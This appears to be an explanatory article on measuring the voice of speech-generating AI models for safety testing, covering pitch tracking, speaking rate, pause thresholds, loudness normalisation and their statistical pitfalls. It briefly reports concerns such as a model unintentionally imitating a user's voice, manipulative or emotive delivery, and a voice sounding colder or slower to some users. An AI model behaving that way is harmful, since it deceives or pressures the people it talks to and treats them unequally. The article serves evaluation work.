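# Measuring the Voice of Speech-Generating AI Models for Safety: Acoustic Features, Statistical Tests and Pitfalls

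## What can a model's voice show that its transcript cannot?

ChatGPT can answer spoken questions aloud in a synthetic voice, and businesses use similar systems to take restaurant bookings and answer customer-service calls. An evaluator checking whether such a system behaves safely can read a transcript or study the recording. Besides the words, the recording contains the identity and accent of the voice, any noise or music the model generated along with the speech, and the prosody. Prosody is the pitch, timing (speed and pauses), loudness and voice quality with which a speaker says the words. Voice quality is how the speaker produces the voice, which may be breathy, creaky or ordinary ("modal" in phonetics).

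A subscription company's phone agent could say "You can still cancel tonight" in two ways that produce the same transcript but sound different to the customer. In one reading, the pitch falls gradually towards the end, the pace is even, the loudness stays level and the voice is modal, so the sentence sounds like plain information. In the other, the agent pauses before "tonight", the pitch jumps on that word, the loudness drops and the voice turns breathy. These changes in all four parts of the prosody make the sentence sound like pressure, or perhaps like a confidence between friends.

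### Two ways of building a voice

The source of a model's prosody depends on how the system is built. In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech system reads it aloud. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the first version of ChatGPT's voice feature worked this way, which made responses slow and stilted and lost information between models. Unless a developer adds a way to pass on the user's tone, the language model receives only the user's words, and the text-to-speech system bases its delivery on the text of the reply and any style setting that comes with it.

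A speech-to-speech model takes in speech and generates the spoken reply itself, without handing finished text to a separate synthesiser. In the usual design, an encoder cuts the incoming sound into short slices and replaces each slice with one or more entries from a fixed codebook, called audio tokens. The model predicts the next token from everything before it, appends that token and repeats, much as a text model does with pieces of words. A decoder then turns the generated tokens into a sound wave. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for an early model of this type, describes GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each piece of output from the pieces before it. One neural network processes all of its inputs and outputs, and it can answer speech in 320 milliseconds on average.

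Several successors were on the market in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 to developers in May (*Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, 2026). It released GPT-Live-1 in ChatGPT in July and to developers in September. GPT-Live-1 is full-duplex, meaning it processes incoming sound while it generates its own, so it can murmur "mhmm" while the user talks or stop when the user interrupts. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for an update, GPT-Live-1.1. Google offers real-time conversation through its Gemini models. In July 2026, ChatGPT users could still select the older mode, a cascade of three models.

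GPT-Live-1 also has features of both designs. It can pass hard questions to a text model in the background and speak the answer when it arrives. So if two of its replies sound different, an evaluator has to check whether the background model supplied different words.

For measurement, the architectures differ in which inputs can affect the voice. In a plain cascade, the synthesiser never receives the user's audio, so if it speaks differently to two users, the difference must come from the reply's text, a setting or chance. An evaluator can also test the synthesiser alone by giving it the same script (the exact text spoken in a recording) many times. A speech-to-speech model receives the user's voice, the earlier conversation and the developer's instructions, and any of them can affect how the reply sounds. It also generates words and delivery together, which makes it harder to keep the words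 fixed while varying something else.

Some of that variation is an advertised feature. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) says developers can set an agent's tone, pace and style through the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations* describes similar control in GPT-Realtime-2, which can sound calm while solving a problem, empathetic with a frustrated user and upbeat after a success. A voice that changes with the situation is therefore not necessarily faulty, and the evaluator has to say which changes would be objectionable and why.

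### Why the safety scores come from the words

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety mostly by adapting tests written for text. It converted the written prompts into speech with a text-to-speech system called Voice Engine and played them to the model. OpenAI states that it scored only the textual content of the replies, except where the audio itself needed evaluation, as in tests for voice cloning. This method let the company reuse text datasets and automatic graders that had taken years of work.

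Grading transcripts is a reasonable way to check whether a model that refuses a request in text also refuses it in speech. On OpenAI's tests of disallowed content, GPT-4o avoided unsafe replies at a rate of 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio, and avoided needless refusals at 0.81 and 0.82. But a grader that reads only transcripts will give the same mark to both readings of the cancellation sentence. OpenAI acknowledged part of this limitation, noting that generated audio can contain background noises, sound effects or an unexpected voice that no transcript captures. It also wrote that erotic or violent speech may be more evocative or harmful than the same content in text. Its safeguard against such speech was still a text filter, which it ran on a transcription of the user's request.

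OpenAI made the exception for voice cloning because, on rare occasions in testing, GPT-4o unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A transcript of such a reply would look normal. OpenAI doesn't explain the cause in the card, though a model that continues a sequence of audio could plausibly continue the voice already in it. The company responded by training the model on a few preset voices made with actors and adding a separate classifier, which checks the audio against the chosen preset as it streams and blocks it when the speaker doesn't match.

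OpenAI reports that the classifier had a recall of 1.0, meaning it caught all the real deviations in the test. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. The table of results doesn't say how many deviant clips were tested, so it's unclear how strongly the perfect recall supports a low miss rate. With no misses in 100 independent clips, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of clips). With 1,000 clips, the bound falls to 0.3%. The classifier checks only whether the right speaker is talking, so a preset voice that slows down or drops to a murmur but remains recognisable should pass.

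Newer documentation covers more kinds of spoken input, but the scoring does not clearly take more account of how the model sounds. For its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI built what it calls voice-native evaluations, with one set of prompts from users who had agreed to share their audio and another set of synthetic speech aimed at difficult cases. OpenAI reports the results by topic. On the synthetic prompts about emotional reliance, for example, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 against 0.72 for the older voice mode. On the real recordings it scored 0.82 against 0.88, a drop that OpenAI calls statistically insignificant. The card contains no measurement of pitch, pace, loudness or voice quality, and it is unclear from the card whether the graders heard the replies or read them. This matters for emotional reliance because a warm, hushed "I'm always here" might deserve a different mark from a brisk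 one.

The update seems to follow the same pattern. In *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, the technology outlet kv.by lists four content categories in which OpenAI found the new models worse than their predecessors: sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and cruelty.

OpenAI considers how its voices come across when it measures product quality. It asked people to compare GPT-Live with the older voice mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes, judging the flow, the interruptions and how natural each conversation felt. It also measures how quickly the model starts to reply after a user stops speaking. The company has published less about using either method to assess safety.

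### What evaluators want to learn from the sound

A model's voice can reveal unequal treatment, such as speaking more slowly, coldly or curtly to some people than to others. OpenAI ran a related test on GPT-4o. It fixed the assistant's voice to a preset called "shimmer" and generated user speech from three of its own system voices and 27 English voice samples, whose speakers came from a wide range of countries. OpenAI found no variation in the model's safety behaviour across the user voices. But it measured only adherence and refusal, so the test would have missed a model that gave everyone the same answer but sounded bored when speaking to some of them.

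A model can also stereotype through its voice, for example by playing a nurse in a high, soft voice and a chief executive in a low, firm one, even if both read the same script. Accent may also show bias, although it isn't prosody in the sense above. Red teamers, the outside testers whom OpenAI asked to look for problems in GPT-4o, noticed it speaking other languages with a non-native accent. OpenAI discussed this as a possible bias towards certain accents and languages, and still warned of non-native accents in some languages when it launched GPT-Live.

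Manipulative delivery is harder to measure. The red teamers feared that false claims would persuade more people in speech, especially if someone instructed the model to speak emotively or emphatically. In a persuasion study with more than 3,800 participants in US states with safe Senate races, OpenAI measured shifts in hypothetical party preference. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by humans, and its live conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the effects were 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips. These results are useful evidence about the voice product as a whole, but they can't isolate the effect of delivery because the study compared a machine with humans. To test the red teamers' concern, OpenAI could compare GPT-4o reading the same script flatly and with emphasis, but the card describes no such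 arm.

To detect deception from a model's voice, evaluators would need a reason to think that its training links falsehood to a particular sound. People have long hoped to catch human liars by their voices, but a model doesn't have the nerves that might give a person away. Honesty tests for voice models have so far not examined the voice. The ones that kv.by describes for GPT-Live-1.1 check whether the model admits to a problem in a programming task, which can be judged from a transcript.

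### From a difference in sound to a claim about behaviour

Suppose that a tester plays one question to a bank's voice agent in two accents, many times each. The replies to the first accent average 150 words a minute and the replies to the second average 138, which is 8% slower. The tester concludes that the agent talks down to people with the second accent. That conclusion needs four things to be true:

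1. The recordings differ. The model samples its output, so two renditions of the same script under the same condition (the factor that the experiment varies on purpose, here the accent) will rarely have exactly the same speed. A handful of recordings can produce a gap of 8% by luck. Instruments err as well, and pitch trackers in particular can report double or half the true frequency.
2. The condition caused the difference. Perhaps the replies to the second accent contained more account numbers, which speakers read out slowly. The wording would then be a confound, something that changes together with the condition and could produce the difference by itself.
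3. Listeners notice. A difference can be real and caused by the accent, and still be too small for a customer to hear.
4. The difference means what the tester says it means. Slow speech can be condescending. It can also be patient, or the agent may simply be matching a user who spoke slowly.

Each of these steps can fail while the other three hold, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the next. A very small p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the accent made no difference) supports the claim that the recordings differ, but it doesn't show what the slowness meant. Uncertainty also compounds, so a tester who is 90% sure of the first step, and 90% sure of each later step given the ones before it, should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

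Not every use needs all four. A monitor that flags deceptive replies from their sound can use a cue that people can't hear, as long as software detects it reliably. Engineers then depend even more on the cue actually indicating deception. A charge of condescension, however, concerns how a person experiences the call, so a difference that nobody can hear does little to support it.

A finding that two voices don't differ needs checking, because it may depend on which feature was measured. Two sets of recordings can have the same average pitch even if pitch rises at the end of every sentence in one set and falls in the other. A tester who compared only the averages would find no difference, but listeners might hear the first voice as hesitant and the second as confident.

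## How is pitch measured, and when is the measurement wrong?

To find an average pitch, or a rise at the end of a sentence, an evaluator needs to estimate the fundamental frequency at many moments in the recording. The fundamental frequency, or F0, is the rate at which a voiced sound repeats, in hertz (cycles per second). When a person makes a voiced sound, each cycle is one opening and closing of the vocal folds. The waveform from a speech model repeats in much the same way, and listeners hear faster repetition as higher pitch. Unvoiced sounds, such as "s" and "f", are mostly noise and don't repeat, so they have no F0.

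A pitch tracker is a program that estimates F0. A common choice is the one in Praat, a free speech-analysis program. Boersma (1993) described the tracker's method in *Accurate short-term analysis of the fundamental frequency and the harmonics-to-noise ratio*, and current versions of Praat still build on it.

### From a sound wave to a pitch curve

The tracker first cuts the recording into short overlapping frames. Each frame has to hold three cycles of the pitch floor, the lowest frequency the user wants to find. With a floor of 75 Hz, three cycles take 3/75 of a second, or 40 milliseconds. A new frame starts every 10 milliseconds, so one second of speech gives 100 pitch estimates.

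Within each frame, the tracker looks for repetition by autocorrelation. It compares the wave x(t) with a copy of itself shifted by a lag τ, multiplying the two point by point and adding up the products:

r(τ) = ∫ x(t) · x(t + τ) dt

Dividing by r(0), the value with no shift, scales the result so that 1 means a perfect match. A voice at 200 Hz repeats every 5 milliseconds, so the result has a peak at τ = 0.005 seconds, which gives an F0 of 1/0.005 = 200 Hz.

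The tracker fades each frame to zero at both ends to avoid sharp edges. This weakens the match at long lags and can make a shorter, wrong lag look best. Boersma corrected for this by dividing the frame's autocorrelation by that of the fading curve. In his example, a wave had an F0 of 140 Hz and a strong resonance at 280 Hz. Before the correction, its autocorrelation was highest at 3.57 milliseconds, the period of the resonance. After the correction, it was highest at 7.14 milliseconds, the true period.

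The tracker then lists candidates for each frame, typically 15 in the standard settings that Praat's *pitch analysis by raw autocorrelation* describes. One is always "unvoiced", and the others are the highest peaks. A frame counts as unvoiced if roughly less than 45% of its energy repeats, or if its loudest point is below roughly 3% of the loudest point in the recording. A wave that repeats every 5 milliseconds also repeats every 10 and every 15, so 100 Hz and 67 Hz match it as well as 200 Hz does. Praat therefore favours higher candidates by 0.01 per octave (a doubling of frequency).

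Finally, Praat picks one candidate per frame so that the whole path has the lowest possible sum of penalties for jumps minus the sum of the candidates' strengths. With a frame every 10 milliseconds, the penalty is 0.35 for a jump of one octave and 0.14 for a switch between voiced and unvoiced.

Suppose noise in a 200 Hz voice makes the match at 10 milliseconds slightly better than the match at 5, say 0.93 against 0.90. After the octave adjustment, 100 Hz scores 0.02 higher. In a single frame, that gain is smaller than the 0.70 penalty for jumping down and back, so the path stays at 200 Hz. Over more than 35 frames in a row, the total gain exceeds 0.70, and Praat reports 100 Hz for over a third of a second. If 100 Hz scores higher in every frame between two pauses, Praat reports it throughout with no jump penalty.

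Boersma tested the path search on a steady 206 Hz tone with added noise, with the octave adjustment lowered to 0.001. The best candidate was 103 Hz in 40% of frames, and the path search corrected all of them. He expected it to do less well on changing sounds, but thought it could still easily correct errors in about 10% of frames.

### Octave errors, creak and breath

A pitch tracker makes an octave error when it reports half or double the true frequency. Trackers can also land on other multiples. If a voice at 150 Hz has a strong resonance at 450 Hz, three times its F0, Praat may report 450 Hz. Since 2023, Praat's *how to choose a pitch analysis method* has recommended a different method for intonation, which filters out higher frequencies before the autocorrelation. On a database with separate recordings of vocal-fold contact, the filter reduced the number of gross frequency errors by a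 factor of more than three. The same page warns that decisions about voicing may have become less predictable. Two studies that used Praat may therefore have used different methods, so an evaluator should report the method and its settings.

Creaky voice can cause octave errors even in a recording without noise. In creak, the vocal folds vibrate slowly and irregularly, and strong and weak cycles may alternate. When they alternate, the wave repeats fully only every second cycle. A tracker that reports half the frequency has found the wave's period correctly, but the result is wrong as a measure of the voice's pitch.

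*Comparison of fundamental frequency estimators with subharmonic voice signals* (Ikuma, Kunduk and McWhorter, 2025) measured how often this happens in 703 recordings of people, most with voice disorders, holding the vowel "ah". The researchers marked the correct F0 by hand in 15,941 intervals of 50 milliseconds. Plain autocorrelation was right in 62% of them, and most of its wrong values were a half, a third or a smaller fraction of the correct one. Adding Praat's path search raised the figure to 88%, but it also made some correct values wrong, mainly in recordings where most frames had these alternating cycles. The voices were much rougher than an assistant's is likely to be, so error rates on ordinary generated speech are probably lower. The path search could still fail in the same way when a model's voice creaks through a whole phrase.

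Creak can also cause Praat to mark voiced frames as unvoiced. Praat's *FAQ* explains that this happens when a voice drops below the pitch floor, as English speakers' voices may at the end of an utterance. Very irregular cycles can have the same result. In breathy voice, escaping air adds noise, and Praat also marks a frame as unvoiced if too little of its energy repeats. Lowering the voicing threshold can recover such frames, but Praat will then also find pitch in sounds that have none.

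Creak tends to occur at low pitch, so losing creaky frames raises the average pitch, while halving their measured pitch lowers it. The same creaky voice can measure too high or too low, depending on the pitch tracker's settings.

### YIN and neural trackers

YIN, which Alain de Cheveigné and Hideki Kawahara published in 2002, subtracts the shifted copy of the wave from the original instead of multiplying the two, as autocorrelation does. For each lag, it adds up the squared differences, so the true period appears as a dip. It then divides each sum by the average of the sums up to that lag and takes the first dip below a threshold, which makes it less likely to report twice the true period. A successor, pYIN, tries many thresholds, keeps several candidates and their probabilities, and searches for the most likely path through them over time.

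Neural trackers learn the relation between sound and pitch from examples. CREPE takes 64 milliseconds of audio and scores 360 possible pitches, spaced a fifth of a semitone apart (a semitone is a twelfth of an octave). Its estimate is a weighted average of the pitches around the highest-scoring one.

Recent benchmarks rank different trackers first. *Voting-based Pitch Estimation with Temporal and Frequential Alignment and Correlation Aware Selection* (Koguchi and Koriyama, 2026) tested nine trackers on speech, singing and musical instruments. *SwiftF0* (Nieradzik, 2025) tested nine on singing, synthesised music and synthetic speech. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the estimate was within half a semitone of the reference. The noisy recordings had a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels.

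| Tracker | Koguchi and Koriyama, clean | Koguchi and Koriyama, noisy | Nieradzik, clean | Nieradzik, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praat | 53.0 | 28.2 | 89.2 | 83.6 |
| pYIN | 72.3 | 61.9 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| CREPE | 75.8 | 62.3 | 70.9 | 72.3 |

Praat does worst of the three trackers in one study and best on clean audio in the other. The search range probably explains part of this. Koguchi and Koriyama searched from 25 to 4,200 Hz, far wider than the range of any speaking voice. A 25 Hz floor makes Praat use 120-millisecond frames, which are long enough to blur quick pitch movements, and the wide range lets in many wrong candidates. CREPE has a fixed range, so the setting shouldn't have made it less accurate. The reference values also matter, because some of Koguchi and Koriyama's came from REAPER, another tracker, run on recordings of vocal-fold contact.

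Generated speech has no vocal folds to record, so it needs another kind of reference. Nieradzik used a Mandarin text-to-speech system that supplies a pitch curve with each recording. The curve is an exact reference as long as the audio follows it. His own tracker, SwiftF0, came first overall, but he had trained it partly on other speech from the same system. He also averaged the scores over all three datasets, so they don't show how well any tracker did on synthetic speech alone.

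His results give a rough idea of how common octave errors are. He scores each tracker's resistance to them as exp(−10 × share of voiced frames with an octave error). The averaged scores imply that Praat made such errors in at least 1.7% of voiced frames on clean audio and at least 5.7% in noise.

A tracker can also estimate pitch accurately in voiced frames but often mislabel which frames are voiced. In the tests in *Unsupervised Instantaneous Phase and Frequency Tracking by Inverse Voice Synthesis* (2026), pYIN was the most accurate tracker on voiced frames but had the lowest overall accuracy because of its voicing decisions. *Harmonic Summation-Based Robust Pitch Estimation in Noisy and Reverberant Environments* (2025) uses a separate error rate for each problem. Gross pitch error is the share of voiced frames in which the estimate is more than 5% off, and voicing decision error is the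 share of all frames wrongly labeled as voiced or unvoiced.

### Choosing the floor and ceiling

The user also chooses a pitch ceiling, above which the tracker ignores candidates. If the floor is too low, the tracker can report half the true pitch, and its analysis frames become longer. If the floor is too high, it misses the lowest pitches in the voice. If the ceiling is too high, the tracker can report double the true pitch or mistake a resonance for the pitch. If the ceiling is too low, it misses high pitches or reports them an octave too low. Praat's older method searches from 75 to 600 Hz by default. *Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Hallur, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) used 75 to 500 Hz for more than 4,000 hours of human conversation.

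If the pitch tracker uses the same search range for every voice, such as 75 to 500 Hz, it can measure a 200 Hz voice as 100 Hz or 400 Hz. The two-pass method narrows the range to fit the voice. The evaluator first runs the tracker with a wide range and finds the quartiles, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the estimates lie. A common rule sets the new floor at 0.75 times the lower quartile and the new ceiling at 1.5 times the upper one. If the quartiles are 185 and 215 Hz, the second pass searches from 139 to 323 Hz, which excludes both 100 and 400 Hz. An expressive voice may need a higher ceiling so that the search includes its real peaks.

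The method relies on a mostly correct first pass. If the tracker halves the pitch in more than a quarter of the frames of a 200 Hz voice, the lower quartile drops to about 100 Hz and the new floor to 75 Hz, which lets the errors through again. For a comparison, the evaluator should pool each voice's recordings from both conditions before calculating the range, because using different settings for each condition would confound the comparison.

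The calculated ceiling also suits only the older Praat method. According to Praat's *pitch analysis by filtered autocorrelation*, the newer method needs a much higher upper limit, called the "pitch top", because its filter weakens even frequencies well below that limit. With a top of 323 Hz, the filter would reduce a 200 Hz component to about 26% of its strength, compared with 80% at the standard top of 800 Hz. The standard range of 50 to 800 Hz may work for both men's and women's voices without adjustment.

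### Turning the curve into numbers

Equal steps in hertz don't sound equal. Listeners hear pitch roughly in ratios, so evaluators convert changes to semitones:

semitones = 12 · log2(f1/f0)

Here f0 is the starting frequency and f1 is the final frequency. A rise of 12 Hz from 100 Hz is 12 · log2(112/100) ≈ 2.0 semitones. From 200 Hz, the same rise is 12 · log2(212/200) ≈ 1.0 semitone. An evaluator who compares a low preset voice with a high one in hertz would record these rises as equal, although the low voice rose about twice as far in semitones.

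The starting pitch also matters when reading published results. Zhou and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Adherence*, told three speech generators to lower their pitch and measured average drops of 7.33, 7.17 and 4.80 Hz. They used semitones for their main pitch comparisons but gave these drops in hertz. The largest drop would be 1.3 semitones for a voice starting at 100 Hz and 0.65 semitones for one starting at 200 Hz.

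Evaluators often use the standard deviation of F0, which measures how far the estimates spread around their mean, as a sign of expressiveness. A few octave errors can inflate it. If the tracker wrongly halves 5% of the frames in a completely monotone 200 Hz voice, the mean falls only to 195 Hz, but the standard deviation rises from zero to 100 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 22 Hz. The median standard deviation in Hallur and colleagues' human conversations was 20.84 Hz, even after they had removed extreme values, so the monotone voice would look normally expressive. Halving 1% of the frames would give a standard deviation of about 10 Hz.

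For each speaker in a conversation, Hallur and colleagues kept only the F0 values between the 10th and 90th percentiles, then calculated the mean, standard deviation and range. In the monotone example, all the frames with halved F0 fall in the lowest tenth, so this trimming restores a mean of 200 Hz and a standard deviation of zero.

Trimming removes real variation too. For normally distributed F0 values, the trimmed standard deviation is only about two thirds of the ordinary one, so the two aren't comparable. Trimming can also delete the change the evaluator is looking for. If a phone agent's pitch jumps on one word of a long reply, the whole jump may lie in the discarded top tenth.

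Hallur and colleagues also excluded a speaker's recording if fewer than 5% of its frames were voiced, since an average of so few pitch estimates is unreliable. That limit suits conversations, in which each person spends much of the time listening. A recording of a single reply contains far less silence, so an evaluator could reasonably require a much higher percentage of voiced frames.

### When one condition is creakier

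Errors that are equally common in both conditions mostly add noise and a shared bias. If one condition makes the voice creakier, they can produce a difference on their own. Suppose a model has the same melody in both conditions, with a true mean of 200 Hz and a standard deviation of 15 Hz. The tracker halves 1% of voiced frames in the ordinary condition and 8% in the creakier one. If the correct values follow a bell curve, the results are:

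| Measure | Ordinary condition | Creakier condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mean F0 | 199 Hz | 192 Hz |
| Standard deviation | 18 Hz | 31 Hz |
| Trimmed mean | 199.8 Hz | 197.7 Hz |
| Trimmed standard deviation | 10.1 Hz | 11.5 Hz |

Without trimming, the creakier voice looks 0.6 semitones lower and 70% more expressive. Trimming removes most of this false difference, but not all of it. In the creakier condition, the halved frames fill most of the discarded bottom tenth, so more of the real low notes remain. More recordings wouldn't help, because each would have the same bias. A real change in voice quality may well be worth reporting, but not as a change in melody.

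To detect the problem, the evaluator can run a second tracker, count the frames in which the two differ by about 12 semitones, and compare the counts between conditions. With three or more trackers, the evaluator can take the median, which stays close to the correct pitch when only one tracker halves it. The trackers should work in different ways, because similar methods tend to fail on the same frames. Koguchi and Koriyama estimate that the error variance of the median is proportional to (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, where n is the number of trackers and ρ is the average correlation between the directions of their errors. With three trackers, the factor is 0.33 if there is no correlation but 0.87 at a correlation of 0.8, which is only slightly better than a single tracker. They also found that trackers can place the same estimate at slightly different times, so the evaluator needs to align the pitch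 curves first.

Plotting the F0 contours also helps. Halved frames appear as sudden drops to a parallel line an octave below, and the evaluator can listen to those moments to check whether the pitch really fell. Averages can hide tracking errors. For the word "the" in one of Nieradzik's recordings, several trackers gave averages between about 212 and 228 Hz, though some of their contours were smooth and others jagged. Those averages span 1.3 semitones, so switching trackers partway through a comparison could create a difference as large as the one under study.

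The evaluator should also report the voiced share, the percentage of frames with an F0 value, for each condition. If it is 55% in one condition and 40% in the other for the same script, the F0 averages describe different parts of the speech. The cause might be breathiness, creak below the tracker's pitch floor or longer pauses. Recalculating the share without the pauses shows whether they explain the difference, and rerunning the tracker with a lower floor shows whether creak does.

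## How are speaking rate, loudness and voice quality measured?

Speaking speed has two standard measures, which differ only in how they treat pauses. Speech rate is the number of words or syllables divided by the total speaking time, pauses included. Articulation rate leaves the pauses out of the time. For W words in T seconds, P of them silent, Hallur and colleagues calculate both in words per minute:

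speech rate = 60 · W / T

articulation rate = 60 · W / (T − P)

Suppose a phone agent speaks 30 words in 12 seconds, including 3 seconds of pauses. Its speech rate, which includes pauses, is 60 · 30/12 = 150 words a minute, and its articulation rate, which excludes them, is 60 · 30/9 = 200. If the agent pauses for two more seconds, the speech rate falls to 60 · 30/14 ≈ 129, but the articulation rate stays at 200. An evaluator who reports only one of these rates will therefore report either a 14% slowdown or no change, depending on which one they choose.

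People slow down partly by pausing. Demol, Verhelst and Verhoeve (2007), in *The duration of speech pauses in a multilingual environment*, analysed four hours of read speech in six European languages and found that speakers paused for longer in total, and varied the length of their pauses more, when reading slowly. In Hallur and colleagues' human conversations, the median speech rate was 176 words a minute, the median articulation rate was 238, and pauses took up about 26% of the time.

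### Finding the words

To measure pauses, an evaluator needs to know when each word starts and ends. The usual method is forced alignment, in which a program works out the timing from a recording and its transcript. *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely used program, MFA. MFA looks up each word in a pronunciation dictionary to turn the transcript into a sequence of speech sounds. An acoustic model, trained on transcribed speech, then scores how well each short slice of the recording matches each sound. Finally, MFA finds the best-scoring way to match the sequence to the recording, keeping the sounds in order and allowing for silence between words.

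Some speech recognisers also output word times, but their training rewards correct words more than exact boundaries. *FA-Bench* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the boundaries from many systems with hand-marked ones. On clean read English, the average error was 22 milliseconds for MFA and 148 for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Whisper placed words about 150 milliseconds too early, and several commercial services placed them more than 50 milliseconds too late. Whisper's errors seem fixable, because a Whisper model trained on hand-marked boundaries in *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) reached an error of 10.5 milliseconds, against 19.1 for MFA on the same recordings.

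An error of 22 milliseconds at each end of a 12-second reply changes the speech rate by less than 0.4%, but pause measurements are more sensitive to timing errors. A constant delay doesn't change a pause's length because it shifts both ends equally, but an aligner that places only the word endings too late shortens every pause. Chu and colleagues found that MFA placed word endings 14 milliseconds into the following silence on clean audio. A 210-millisecond pause could then measure 196 milliseconds and fall below a 200-millisecond threshold.

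The aligner also needs the words the model actually spoke, because it will assign a position in the audio to every word in the script, even one the model skipped. To avoid this, an evaluator can run a speech recogniser first, compare its output with the script, and align the corrected text. The evaluator also needs to spell out numerals, since "4821" is at least four words when spoken.

Syllables are a fairer unit than words when two replies have different texts, because words differ in length. The simplest method is to count the vowels in each word's dictionary pronunciation. But speakers often drop sounds, so this method may count three syllables in "probably" when the speaker said two. In the conversational recordings that Chu and colleagues used, 58.7% of words departed from the dictionary pronunciation. Other programs count peaks of loudness in the voiced parts of the sound, which follows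 the actual speech more closely but can merge quick syllables. If both conditions use the same script, their word counts and dictionary syllable counts are the same, so the choice between the two units doesn't affect the percentage difference in rate.

### How long must a silence be to count as a pause?

Saying "p", "t" or "k" briefly stops the airflow and creates a short silence, so most researchers ignore silences shorter than some threshold. Hallur and colleagues use 0.2 seconds, a common value. Thresholds in research on second-language fluency have ranged from 0.1 to 1 second, according to *Choosing a threshold for silent pauses to measure second language fluency*.

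The choice of pause threshold can create a false difference in articulation rate. Suppose two recordings of a 30-word script each contain 9 seconds of actual speech, so the true articulation rate is 200 words a minute in both. The first has ten pauses of 0.18 seconds, and the second has five of 0.3 seconds. With a threshold of 0.2 seconds, the program counts the pauses in the first recording as speech. It therefore divides 30 words by 10.8 seconds and reports 167 words a minute, 17% lower than the rate for the second recording.

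Short pauses are common enough for the choice of minimum pause length to matter. Campione and Véronis, in *A Large-Scale Multilingual Study of Silent Pause Duration*, measured about 6,000 pauses in five languages. In read speech, 8.2% were shorter than 0.2 seconds, and the share ranged from 2.9% in Spanish to 17.9% in Italian. They also report that read French had longer pauses than spontaneous French before they discarded pauses under 0.2 seconds, and shorter ones afterwards. Their table supports this only in part, because before any threshold the read pauses had a higher median but a lower mean. Still, repeating the analysis with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 seconds takes little work, and an evaluator should distrust a result that appears with only one of them.

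The mean is higher than the median because a few very long pauses pull it up. Campione and Véronis found an arithmetic mean of 487 milliseconds for both English and Italian, but the geometric means, which give less weight to long pauses, were 453 and 408 milliseconds. They recommend taking the logarithm of each duration before running any test that assumes a bell curve.

### Why short clips give unstable rates

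A single pause has a large effect on the speaking rate of a short clip. Eight words in 3 seconds is 160 words a minute, and adding a 0.4-second pause lowers that to 141, a fall of 12%. The same pause would lower the rate of the 12-second reply by only 3%.

Arantes and Lima (2017), in *Towards a Methodology to Estimate Minimum Sample Length for Speaking Rate*, tested how much speech is needed for a measured speaking rate to stabilize. Eight Brazilian Portuguese speakers read a 144-word text at three speeds. The researchers recalculated the cumulative rate after every syllable and used a statistical test to find the point where it began to fluctuate less. On average, that took about 9 seconds. Hallur and colleagues cite a later average of 12.1 seconds, with most values between 7.9 and 16.2, and discard any stretch of speech shorter than that average.

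In Arantes and Lima's readings, the settled rate still differed from the rate of the whole text, by about 4% for articulation rate and 8% for speech rate, and it was nearly always too high. An 8% error is as large as the gap between the two accents in the earlier example of the bank's voice agent. Averaging many clips reduces the random part of the error, but the upward bias cancels only if the clips in both conditions are about equally long.

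Phrase length can also affect how fast someone actually speaks. Quené (2008), in *Multilevel modeling of between-speaker and within-speaker variation in spontaneous speech tempo*, analysed interviews with 160 Dutch-speaking teachers and found that articulation rate depended mainly on phrase length, because speakers shorten their sounds when they have a long phrase ahead. A model trained on human speech may well do the same.

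### Loudness and the level of a file

A digital recording is a list of numbers, or samples, usually scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The root-mean-square (RMS) level is the standard measure of how strong the signal is. A program squares the N samples, averages the squares, takes the square root and converts the result to decibels:

level = 20 · log10(√((x₁² + … + x_N²)/N))

A level of 0 dB corresponds to an RMS of 1, so speech has negative levels. Halving every sample lowers the level by 6 dB. The level is computed from the file, so it doesn't measure how loud the speech was in the room, which depends on the listener's volume setting.

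Pauses lower the level even if the voice doesn't get quieter. If a quarter of the file is silent, the average of the squares is 0.75 of its value during speech, which lowers the level by about 1.2 dB (10 · log10(0.75) ≈ −1.2). In the earlier example, the agent's two extra seconds of pause raise the silent share from 25% to 36% and lower the level by another 0.7 dB. An evaluator who measures whole files would report a slower and softer voice when only the pauses had changed. Calculating the level from only the spoken parts avoids this error.

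RMS treats all frequencies alike, but human hearing is less sensitive to low ones. Psychologists measure perceived loudness in phons and sones. A sound has a loudness of 60 phons if it seems as loud as a 1,000 Hz tone at 60 dB. Sones are proportional to perceived loudness, so a sound that seems twice as loud has twice as many sones, which takes an increase of roughly 10 phons. Calculating either one requires knowing the actual playback level. Broadcasters use LUFS, which can be calculated from a file alone. A LUFS meter filters the sound to reflect the ear's sensitivity and measures it in blocks of 0.4 seconds. It ignores blocks that are nearly silent or much quieter than the rest, so long pauses have little effect on the result.

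Many speech APIs and processing scripts adjust recordings to a common loudness. Suppose a model speaks 4 dB more quietly when it is told to be sympathetic. If the API adjusts each file to the same LUFS value before delivering it, the difference disappears, and the evaluator may conclude that the instruction had no effect on loudness.

Normalisation can also create a difference in loudness. A script that equalises the RMS level of whole files would raise the agent's 14-second reply by 0.7 dB more than the 12-second one, so the voice with longer pauses would come out louder. Peak normalisation scales each file by its loudest sample, so if one emphatic word has twice the peak of anything else in the reply, the rest of the reply ends up 6 dB quieter than it would without that word.

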